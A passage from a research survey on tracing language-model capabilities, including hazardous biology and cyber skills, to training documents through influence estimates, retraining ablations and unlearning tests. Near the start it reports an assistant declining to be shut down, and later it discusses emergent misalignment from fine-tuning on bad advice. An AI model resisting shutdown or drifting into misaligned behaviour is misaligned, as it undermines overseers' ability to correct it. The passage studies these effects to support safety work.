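Text can also be influential without supporting the answer. Grosse and colleagues studied a response in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave. A search for text supporting the assistant's statement would probably have missed this scene.

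Berdoz and colleagues compared text search with influence estimates on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books. Their own method trains one copy of the model towards a generated sentence and another copy away from it, then ranks training passages by how much the loss on them differs between the copies. To test a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top 20 passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. On the Wikipedia model, passages from BM25, the word-matching formula used for the song lyrics, changed it by 68 per cent, close to the 77 per cent for their own method. BM25 probably did well there because the sentences stated facts and the relevant passages used the same names. It did much worse on the book model, where the influence was mostly a matter of style, with a change of 104 per cent compared with 471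 per cent for their method.

### From one answer to many

To attribute a capability, f has to summarise performance on many tasks. The obvious choice is an average over a set of questions.

The mathematics of averaging is simple. Let f₁ to f_k be the scores on k questions, and let f̄ be their average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

I_f̄(x) = −[(1/k) Σ_q ∇f_q]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*) = (1/k) Σ_q I_{f_q}(x)

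A document's influence on the average is the average of its influences on the individual questions. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, show that this saves a great deal of computation. One backward pass through training gives every example's influence on any weighted sum of queries, so an average over 1,000 questions takes one pass. Finding the influence on each question separately takes 1,000. (Their own methods estimate the separate influences from a smaller number of well-chosen sums.)

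Deciding what to sum is much harder. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Document A has an influence of 0.9 on one question and none on the rest, while document B has an influence of 0.02 on every question. B ranks first by mean influence (0.02 against 0.009), but A ranks first by maximum influence (0.9 against 0.02). A might be the only clear account of a difficult laboratory step, and B might be a general textbook.

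The mean also depends on the mix of questions. If three of the 100 questions had concerned A's laboratory step, A's average would have been 0.027 and it would have ranked first. The people who wrote the test therefore helped decide which documents count as responsible, probably without intending to. The maximum is less sensitive to the mix, but it requires a separate score for every question, and when the scores are noisy, the largest of 100 will often be a fluke.

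An average can also miss that a procedure works only if every step is right. Suppose a model gets the two steps of a procedure right with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, so its chance of completing both is 0.009. A document that raises either probability by 0.01 has the same influence on their average. But raising the first increases the chance of completing the procedure by only 0.0001, while raising the second increases it by 0.009, which is 90 times as much. For a hazardous procedure, the chance of completing it is closer to what a safety team cares about than the average is.

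Most capability tests report accuracy, which is a poor target for these methods because it stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.40. If a document moves these to 0.34 and 0.36, the model still picks the wrong option and accuracy doesn't change, though one more small shift could change the answer. Researchers therefore use the loss or the log-probability of the right answer instead. In Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC predicted changes in loss before, during and after the arithmetic skill appeared, with an LDS between 0.61 and 0.93. Accuracy changed by only a handful of problems before the main jump in ability.

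But loss also depends on things other than skill. In the same experiments, the training examples with worked solutions had the same layout as the test problems, so their influence came from both arithmetic and formatting. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* adds that attribution has little signal to use when a model scores near chance. If a model can't do the task, its log-probabilities may mostly reflect biases, such as favoring one answer letter, and the top-ranked documents would then be those that encouraged the bias.

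One partial remedy is to choose f as the score on dangerous questions minus the score on ordinary biology questions. A document's influence on f is then its influence on the first score minus its influence on the second, and these tend to cancel out for a document that teaches English or basic biology. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes a study by Coalson and colleagues that used a similar subtraction for toxic language, after finding that common function words had inflated many documents' scores. But subtraction could also hide a document that is essential for both kinds of question.

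### A map of social reasoning

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to whole capabilities in Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They chose Olmo 3 because the non-profit Ai2 had published both the model and its training corpus, so they could confirm which documents the model had trained on (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026).

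The corpus has about 1.26 billion documents after deduplication. Matlin and colleagues sorted most of them into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million, or less than 0.5% of the corpus. They scored these with TrackStar, a method based on projected gradients, then averaged the scores over the documents in each bin and the questions in each benchmark. They averaged within bins because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret.

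The benchmarks covered social and scientific subjects, with a reasoning test and a knowledge test for each, so the comparison could separate a test's subject from the kind of ability it requires. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning in science. For knowledge, one part of the general knowledge test MMLU covers the social sciences and another covers science and technology.

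Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's influence profile correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06 with social science knowledge, 0.09 with science and technology knowledge and 0.22 with science reasoning). Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. A researcher looking for the sources of "social understanding" could reasonably have chosen either SocialIQA or the social science questions, and the two choices would have produced almost unrelated profiles. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues more generally that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability. For a hazardous skill, multiple-choice questions about virology and a test of laboratory troubleshooting might likewise lead to different documents.

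The most striking bin held literary text in a customer-support format. Matlin and colleagues standardised the scores, so that 1 means one standard deviation above the average bin. This bin scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.3 for social science knowledge, −5.8 for science and technology knowledge and −1.9 for science reasoning. When they instead weighted the scores by whether the model answered correctly, the same bin scored +6.0 for science reasoning. So even with the benchmark fixed, the choice of target changed the sign. (A negative score means that the bin's gradients oppose those of the questions, and it doesn't mean that the text is harmful.)

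To check the map, Matlin and colleagues ran an unlearning procedure on the highest-scoring documents in each of the 24 topics and, separately, on random documents from the same topic, using three random seeds per topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The extra drop was 0.2 points on each of the two knowledge benchmarks, and it wasn't statistically significant for social science. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did more damage, by 0.26 points. The high-scoring documents therefore matter more than random ones for social reasoning, but the evidence for the other abilities is weak or absent. Unlearning is also a less direct check than retraining, as the synthetic textbooks showed.

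TrackStar may be part of the problem. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on the Wikipedia model, although they left out one of its components. Its top 20 passages changed the probability of a sentence by 10.3 per cent, barely more than the 8.9 per cent for random passages. Averaging such scores over thousands of documents and questions can reduce random error but not systematic error.

Averaging can also hide important data. Lee and colleagues divided their arithmetic training text into four families. Worked examples and simple facts such as "412 + 6 = 418" were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of text blocks as in the whole corpus, and about equally common among the most harmful 5 per cent. The positive and negative scores largely cancelled, so the mean for each family was near zero. Yet a model that continued training without any worked examples solved none of the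 test problems, while models that lost the same amount of random text solved an average of 148 out of 200. Choosing a forget set by mean influence could therefore have missed the text that the skill depended on most.

Matlin and colleagues repeated their study on two other open models with different training corpora. Unlearning again did selective damage, but the map of influential bins was specific to each corpus, so a developer can't reuse another model's map. Making a map also takes a lot of computing. The Olmo 3 study took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, including the sorting and the unlearning.

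A developer would need more than this kind of map to build a forget set. The largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the study drew samples of similar size from nearly every bin. A bin's mean describes its typical document, so a huge bin with a modest mean could contribute far more in total to a capability than a small, top-ranked bin. A developer would also have to choose individual documents within each bin, using the single-document scores that Matlin and colleagues found too noisy.

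## Does a capability rest on a few documents or on very many?

A model may know the year a library opened because of a handful of web pages, and a developer could delete those pages and lose little else. This is concentrated dependence on the training data, the only kind that allows a short forget set. The model's ability to subtract depends on the data diffusely. It may come from millions of pages, most of which nobody would want to delete. A dangerous skill probably involves both kinds of dependence.

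### Facts and calculations

The best-known comparison is by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. The factual questions were typically about things like the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing short sums, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million passages evenly across training and used EK-FAC to estimate each passage's influence on the model's answer, including its working.

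They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01 per cent. For factual questions, they found it 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, even though they counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate passages. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find some of the steps elsewhere in the sample, in passages that ranked lower.

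The passages that ranked highly for reasoning tended to explain a method. With the larger model, the top 100 for every slope question included code or a formula for calculating a slope. Across both models, only 20 different passages accounted for all of these appearances. A passage's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on another with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Shared formatting explains some of the correlation between slope questions, but the correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar and needed no calculation.

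Code was also over-represented near the top of the reasoning rankings. Passages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with much discussion of programming, were about ten times as common there as in the training data, and other code was about twice as common. But code was similarly over-represented at the bottom, among passages that made the answers less likely, so these rankings don't show the net effect of deleting it.

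The results only partly support the idea that facts depend on few documents and reasoning on many. Relative to the amount of information in an answer, single passages usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts. Yet in the larger model, the top passages held a greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact repeatedly to memorise it, which would spread the influence over several documents. Noise could also explain the difference, since the top passage for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question. The evidence is stronger that reasoning questions of the same type share influential documents, while each fact has its own.

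In a small removal test described in an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model (trained it further on a narrower dataset) on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves counting and subtraction. When they left out the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores, accuracy averaged 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they left out 2,000 at random. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, leaving out the top 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for a random 2,500. The influence scores therefore identified data that affected accuracy, but each test used only 50 questions and none of the removed data came from pretraining.

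A more serious limit is that the main study covers only a small sample of the training data (5 million passages, or 2.5 billion tokens), so the models could have learned to reason from rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for simple arithmetic, because the passages they did find were plainly relevant. The assumption that the sample didn't miss the important documents is much weaker for a dangerous laboratory method, because if only a few documents describe the method, a small sample would probably contain none of them.

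### Influential text that doesn't state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they scored every passage rather than a sample. The paper introduced TrackStar, which Matlin and colleagues later used to map social reasoning. TrackStar computes each passage's gradient, shrinks the entries that tend to be large, and compresses the result to a list of 65,536 numbers. It also rescales every list to the same geometric length, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate. The stored lists took up 87 terabytes.

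BM25, the word-matching formula, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. Its top ten included one for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. A single extra training step on one of them raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised that probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

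Berdoz and colleagues left out a component of TrackStar, which may be why it did so poorly in their test. Leaving out one step can make a large difference. When Chang and colleagues removed the rescaling step from a simplified version of their method, the gain fell from 1.95 points to 0.04.

A passage can help a model to produce a fact without stating it. One test sentence was about where a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died, and the answer was Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities. Another passage gave a poet's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes it likely that his native language was Dutch. Among facts that came up between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40 per cent of the top passages stated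 the fact, and a similar share didn't state it but matched at least part of a name in it.

A developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may therefore leave enough related text for the model to make a good guess. But the influential passages and the passages that state the fact overlapped more in larger models and with more training, which is encouraging for anyone building a forget set by searching for explicit statements. Very common facts were an exception. Fewer of their most influential passages stated them, perhaps because the model had learned them early and the gradients had shrunk by the end of training. A document that taught the model something early could get a low influence score for the same reason.

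### How often a model has to see a fact

A model may not learn a fact from a document, even one that states it clearly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained Olmo models and inserted passages about invented subjects. Each time a passage appeared, the probability the model assigned to its facts jumped, then faded over the following steps. These gains accumulated if the appearances were close enough together. The researchers infer that if a fact's appearances are further apart than a limit they call the learnability threshold, the model never learns it well enough to produce it, however long training continues. Gains from paraphrases faded more slowly than gains from exact copies, so a model may retain a technique longer after training on ten independent accounts of it than on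 ten copies of one.

The number of times a fact must appear before a model learns it varies from fact to fact. The 1-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that occurred ten times or fewer and forgot some that occurred more than 1,000 times. Still, frequency is on average a strong predictor of whether a model learns a fact, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship across languages.

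Larger models can recall a fact after fewer appearances in the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency and estimated how popular facts had to be for models to recall them 60 per cent of the time. The required popularity fell roughly as a power of model size. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also suggests that larger models need fewer appearances, though its evidence comes from only three models.

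The number of documents a model needs to learn a capability affects how complete a forget set has to be. In the earlier example, a search that missed nine laboratory documents still succeeded, because the model needed ten. A larger model trained on the same corpus might need only five, in which case the same forget set would fail.

### Skills that share their sources

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared several abilities in the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public. They took pairs of related phrases from questions and answers, counted how often each pair occurred together in a document, and checked whether the models' probabilities correlated with those counts. A strong correlation suggests that a model is reproducing the statistics of its training data. The rank correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions and grew with model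 size, but they found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics.

The mathematics result is weak evidence, because the base Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. The translation result is more informative. The models did better in languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus, so the ability depended on relevant data, but larger models also produced more phrase pairs that were absent from the corpus. Specialist knowledge fell in between, with a correlation that exceeded 0.25 but shrank in larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to the rarity of such knowledge in the corpus. Much hazardous knowledge is specialist, so it may follow this pattern more closely than the pattern for trivia.

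An influence ranking can also look concentrated when the capability itself rests on very many documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied induction heads, model components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. In the smallest Pythia model, the top 10 per cent of training samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence on these heads. In models of up to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential samples from the period when the heads form delayed their development, but they eventually reached a similar strength. Removing random samples had almost no effect. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95 per cent of the samples in that period.

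So a few samples sped up the process, but the rest of the corpus was enough to complete it. This is a reason not to treat the steep rankings in Ruis and colleagues' study as evidence that a short forget set would remove reasoning. The influential samples would also have been hard to find by topic, because they included repetitive XML, LaTeX and gibberish.

Later work supports the idea that models learn reusable methods. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) found that, during fine-tuning, hard mathematics examples improved coding and easy code examples improved mathematics. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), models learned invented algorithms from Python examples and could then use them in other programming languages. A 1-billion-parameter model in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) was trained on solutions of at most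 ten steps but solved a problem that needed eleven. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) added abstract, algorithmic data that concerned no real subject, and the models then learned more from ordinary text and code, even when the added data made up only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training tokens.

It is less clear how many documents a method requires. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* that fine-tuning on a small set of good worked examples can beat fine-tuning on a massive one, but a fine-tuned model already has what it learned in pretraining. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a small model that continued training without worked examples solved no test problems. A method can therefore depend on one recognisable kind of text when the corpus offers no substitute.

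### What this implies for a dangerous skill

Making a biological weapon would take some rare facts and a great deal of ordinary laboratory practice. A developer might be able to list the documents that contain the rare facts. The ordinary practice comes from textbooks, published methods and troubleshooting threads, and removing all of those would also make the model useless to biologists.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fit this account, since they lost facts but kept the ability to use them. The tests mix facts and skills. *RepSelect* (2026) starts from a version of the WMDP biology questions that earlier researchers had edited to remove those testing skill, because the work required answers that a model could recall.

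The cybersecurity questions depend even more on skill. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any longer word from each correct answer appeared in the WMDP forget texts. It found a match for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. Of five cybersecurity matches that the researchers read closely, four were coincidences. In one of these, the shared word was "checksum", which appeared in an error log in the forget texts and in a question asking what a short C program would print. A model can answer that question by following the program, a skill it could have learned from any ordinary code. *SHRED* estimates that the forget texts could have taught only 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, but five examples are too few to support such a narrow range. With one genuine match in five, the true rate of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere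 from under 1 to about 70 per cent, so the forget texts could have taught anywhere from almost none to a third of the questions.

But some methods may not be hard to remove. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation between different types of reasoning, so the documents that helped with slopes generally weren't the ones that helped with equations. Someone who wanted a model that couldn't calculate slopes could search for explanations of slopes and remove them, which would mainly affect people who need to calculate slopes. Laboratory practice is difficult to remove because harmless and harmful work share it. If a technique is useful only for weapons, its documents might be as easy to list as those for a rare fact.

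If a procedure fails without one rare fact, a developer can stop the model from completing it unaided by removing that fact and leaving the shared methods in place. But a user can supply missing facts or methods in the prompt. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), giving models a written procedure generally improved their answers more than giving them relevant facts.

No public study appears to have tested any of this by tracing a dangerous skill to its training documents. The nearest work, such as the influence estimates in *Bergson*, uses proxy knowledge, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to practical skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a higher score on WMDP's chemistry questions doesn't show that a model could carry out a multi-step task. A proper study would need a realistic test of the dangerous skill and access to the full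 corpus. Its main result would be a ranked list of documents that could help someone learn the skill, which is a good reason not to publish it.

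## Does removing the top-ranked documents remove the capability?

Researchers can test an influence ranking directly with a retraining ablation. They remove the top-ranked documents, train a new model on the rest, and check whether it still has the capability.

A drop in test score after removing the top-ranked documents means little without a comparison. Suppose a model's score falls from 60 to 45 per cent when researchers remove the top-ranked tenth of the corpus. If removing a random tenth lowers it to 46, the ranking is barely better than chance. If removing a tenth chosen by a keyword search for the topic lowers it to 35, the ranking is worse than a method that takes much less computation. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two models trained on the same data can differ by a few points. Every run should also have the same number of training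 updates, since the same number of passes through a smaller corpus gives fewer.

### Documents or tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used this test on toxic language. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, and used EK-FAC to score each training example by its average influence on a large set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained from scratch. To measure toxicity, they had the model continue each prompt 25 times and recorded the worst score from an automatic classifier.

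Removing up to 10 per cent of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose by 21 per cent and its accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13 per cent.

Filtering by content worked better. When the researchers replaced every example that contained a banned word with clean text, average toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.413, or 26 per cent. Replacing the examples that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it to 0.339, or 39 per cent, and neither filter did much harm to fluency. (The classifier had an advantage, because it also scored the results.)

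Scoring whole documents is a problem when a long web page contains only one offensive sentence, so Coalson and colleagues scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on non-toxic completions. They selected about 2 per cent of all tokens and retrained the model with a penalty for predicting them. Toxicity in the 160-million-parameter model fell to 0.101, less than a fifth of its original level.

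Penalising text goes further than removing it, because the penalty trains the model against the text. A fairer comparison comes from a 410-million-parameter model, for which the researchers also tried ignoring the selected tokens. The model still read them as context but wasn't trained to predict them. This reduced toxicity from 0.571 to 0.30 without changing perplexity, compared with 0.356 for the classifier filter and 0.14 for the penalty. Ignoring 2 per cent of the tokens therefore achieved about three-fifths of the penalty's reduction. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of selecting tokens instead of whole documents, because the earlier document scores had no subtraction for non-toxic text.

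In a more controlled experiment, Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When each fact had one document, TRAK found that document about 90 per cent of the time. When each fact had 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them.

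Only a few tokens in each document stated the fact, and averaging over the whole document buried their scores. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The second gradient is that of the negative log-odds, another measure of how badly the model predicted the token. A model that has learned a fact well gives the key token a probability p close to 1, so the factor (1 − p) is close to 0 (0.01 when p = 0.99) and nearly eliminates that token's contribution. The tokens from which the model learned the fact can therefore have some of the smallest gradients in the document.

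Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. For one simple attribution method, this raised the share of responsible documents found from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The test used 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distracting documents. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds alone improved results in retraining tests by a factor of up to 4.9.

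This is a reason to build a forget set from passages instead of whole documents. A 20-page paper with one dangerous paragraph could rank low because of its other pages, and deleting the whole paper would lose those pages too. The deletion guarantee would still apply, because the corpus can be treated as a collection of passages. But someone would have to decide where each passage ends. Coalson and colleagues got their best results by adding one neighbouring token to each selected token. Toxicity in the 410-million-parameter model was 0.44 with no neighbours and 0.48 with two.

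### Deleting one kind of text

In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues removed a capability by deleting one kind of text. Half of their training data was web text, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four equal families. They withheld problems that require adding first and then multiplying, and used 200 of these as the test.

The ablation started from a 152-million-parameter model that could already solve 17 of the 200 problems. In each version, the researchers removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text and trained the model on the rest for eight passes, with three random seeds.

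| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 (average) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple facts, such as "412 + 6 = 418" | 126 |
| Code that carries out the steps | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

The zero may be partly due to the format that the worked examples shared with the test. The trained models could solve at most 2 per cent of a separate set of arithmetic problems when the questions were in plain English. The simple facts had a different format and never chained two operations together, so the drop of 22 in problems solved without them is clearer evidence that the content mattered. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret, because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining text.

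This experiment selected text by family, not by influence score. The scores for individual blocks predicted the results of retraining well over short stretches of training but not over a full run. In the 86-million-parameter model, lengthening one window to 400 updates lowered the LDS to −0.08. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two factors governing this type of error.

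Even an accurate ranking applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks again with a different batch size or optimiser, the new ranking's correlation with the original was between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different random seeds agreed no better, and the top 5 per cent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. This is a serious problem for a forget set, because the deletion guarantee compares the unlearned model with the full distribution of models that retraining could produce, and a list of the blocks that mattered most in one run may be little better than a random list for the next.

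The patterns for whole families did carry over between runs. In the larger model, ranking the four arithmetic families by their share of the most helpful blocks gave the same order as ranking them by how much damage deleting each one caused, though two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24.

A ranking can also look sensible and be wrong. A simpler method, which multiplies the gradients of the training text and the test problems, placed arithmetic among the helpful text and web text among the harmful, but its LDS was close to zero.

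Removing documents from one training phase can miss the effect of earlier phases. Lee and colleagues gave the same 800 updates of arithmetic training to two small models, one first trained on code and the other on web text. The model trained on code solved 130 problems, while the other solved 26. Yet deleting code from the arithmetic phase did no more damage than deleting random text. A developer who can afford to retrain only the last phase could wrongly conclude that code was irrelevant.

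### How much to remove, and larger models

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, varied how much ranked text they removed, from 128 blocks to a quarter of the corpus. They trained GPT2-small (124 million parameters) on 232,585 blocks from Wikipedia. For each of ten test passages, they removed the blocks that ranked highest for that passage, retrained with three seeds, and measured the change in perplexity. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked blocks.

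| Blocks removed | Change after removing the highest-ranked | Change after removing the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1 per cent | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10 per cent | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25 per cent | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The experiment had no random control, and models trained on less data also got fewer updates. But both limitations applied equally to removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked blocks, so the large gap between the two results shows that the scores contained real information. The top quarter of the corpus has 454 times as many blocks as the top 128, but removing it did only 15 times as much damage. The effect was therefore concentrated at the top of the ranking. It also kept growing at every size tested, so the results give no natural cutoff for the list.

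Scores for single blocks were less reliable. In a separate test with 1,024 blocks, the researchers removed 50 blocks one at a time and repeated everything with 50 seeds, a total of 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40.

Removing top-ranked documents had a weaker effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful text makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned the model, OLMo 3, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20 per cent lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential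 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. They trained 12 models for each comparison, so in this case the ranking did carry over between random seeds.

They also removed the 20 per cent that a safety classifier rated most harmful, which made no significant difference. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier identified the bad examples almost perfectly, and more accurately than the influence scores did, but filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by the classifier. So influence scores can add something to a search by content.

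But removing the top-ranked examples didn't come close to removing the behaviour. In a further experiment, training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it, so the 80 per cent left after removing any 20 per cent is far more than enough to cause it. The scores identified examples with stronger effects, but no small group of examples was responsible.

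Removal works better when much of the data is harmless. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that filtering out the highest-scoring examples from mixed datasets substantially reduced an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B. Removal is less reliable when the harmful data has no recognisable content. For example, a model can pick up another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering by influence worked inconsistently across models and preferences.

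These three studies concern behaviour learned in fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining, the best evidence is still O'Brien and colleagues' ablation, which removed documents selected by topic and reduced the score on one test to chance. No published study appears to have repeated it with documents chosen by influence.

### Why unlearning is a poor substitute

Retraining without the top-ranked documents takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes apply an unlearning method to those documents instead, as Matlin and colleagues did for social reasoning. They treat a drop in performance as evidence that the documents mattered. However, unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

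In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They made Llama 3 unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the model.

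For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This held for all three unlearning methods, and for a version of the WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. Even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25 per cent, fine-tuning on the events still brought back most of the missing years.

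Unlearning is therefore a misleading test of a forget set. Suppose a developer has found 90 of the 100 laboratory documents in the example and runs an unlearning method on them. The method may suppress the whole subject, including what the model learned from the other ten. The model then fails the capability test and the list looks complete, although a model retrained without the 90 would still have the capability. A weak unlearning method can instead make a good list look useless. Jha and colleagues' experiment with song lyrics showed how much the result depends on the method.

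The results differed for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, further fine-tuning recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same further fine-tuning, so these two methods had removed nearly all of the information. Experiments that add facts by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

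The test also has no direct equivalent for skills. It requires pieces of knowledge so separate that learning some of them doesn't help with the rest, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that an ability such as coding is hard to divide this way.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Comparing top-ranked, random and topic-based removal with three seeds each takes nine training runs, which is why the retraining tests in *GRASP* (2026) use a model with only 50 million parameters. Li and colleagues scored the fine-tuning data of a 70-billion-parameter model, but they checked the scores by adding one training step instead of retraining. A developer of a large model would need to know whether the results of removing documents from small models' training data also hold at full size.

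In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. For each size, they recorded how the choice of dataset changed the loss on six tests. The changes in a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those in the largest, which used 175 times as much computation, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The 40-million-parameter models were less reliable predictors on the reading test SQuAD and the trivia test TriviaQA.

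Those datasets differed in ways such as whether all the text came from Wikipedia, which is a much bigger change than removing a few thousand documents. Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether scores for individual examples transfer. On image classifiers, scores from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as the large model's own scores did, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21, but both numbers are low. With language models, they used scores from smaller models to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model, which improved its results on two tests. The improvement didn't shrink until the smaller model used only a quarter as much computation. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing data.

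Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Coalson and colleagues used each of their models to choose toxic tokens for the others, and the choice of model changed the toxicity score by at most 0.044. The models they trained from scratch had up to 1 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues found that one model's rankings helped to filter another's data, but not as well as the second model's own rankings. They also found that the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. Lee and colleagues' block rankings didn't transfer even between two runs of the same model. Broad categories of text seem to transfer better than lists of individual examples, perhaps because differences between single examples depend more on chance.

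Testing on a small model could rank the documents correctly but still lead to removing too few, because larger models can often learn a fact from fewer appearances. If a small model retrained without the forget set keeps the skill, the set is too small, and a larger model trained on the same text will probably have the skill too. Even if the small model loses the skill, the forget set may still be too small for the larger one.

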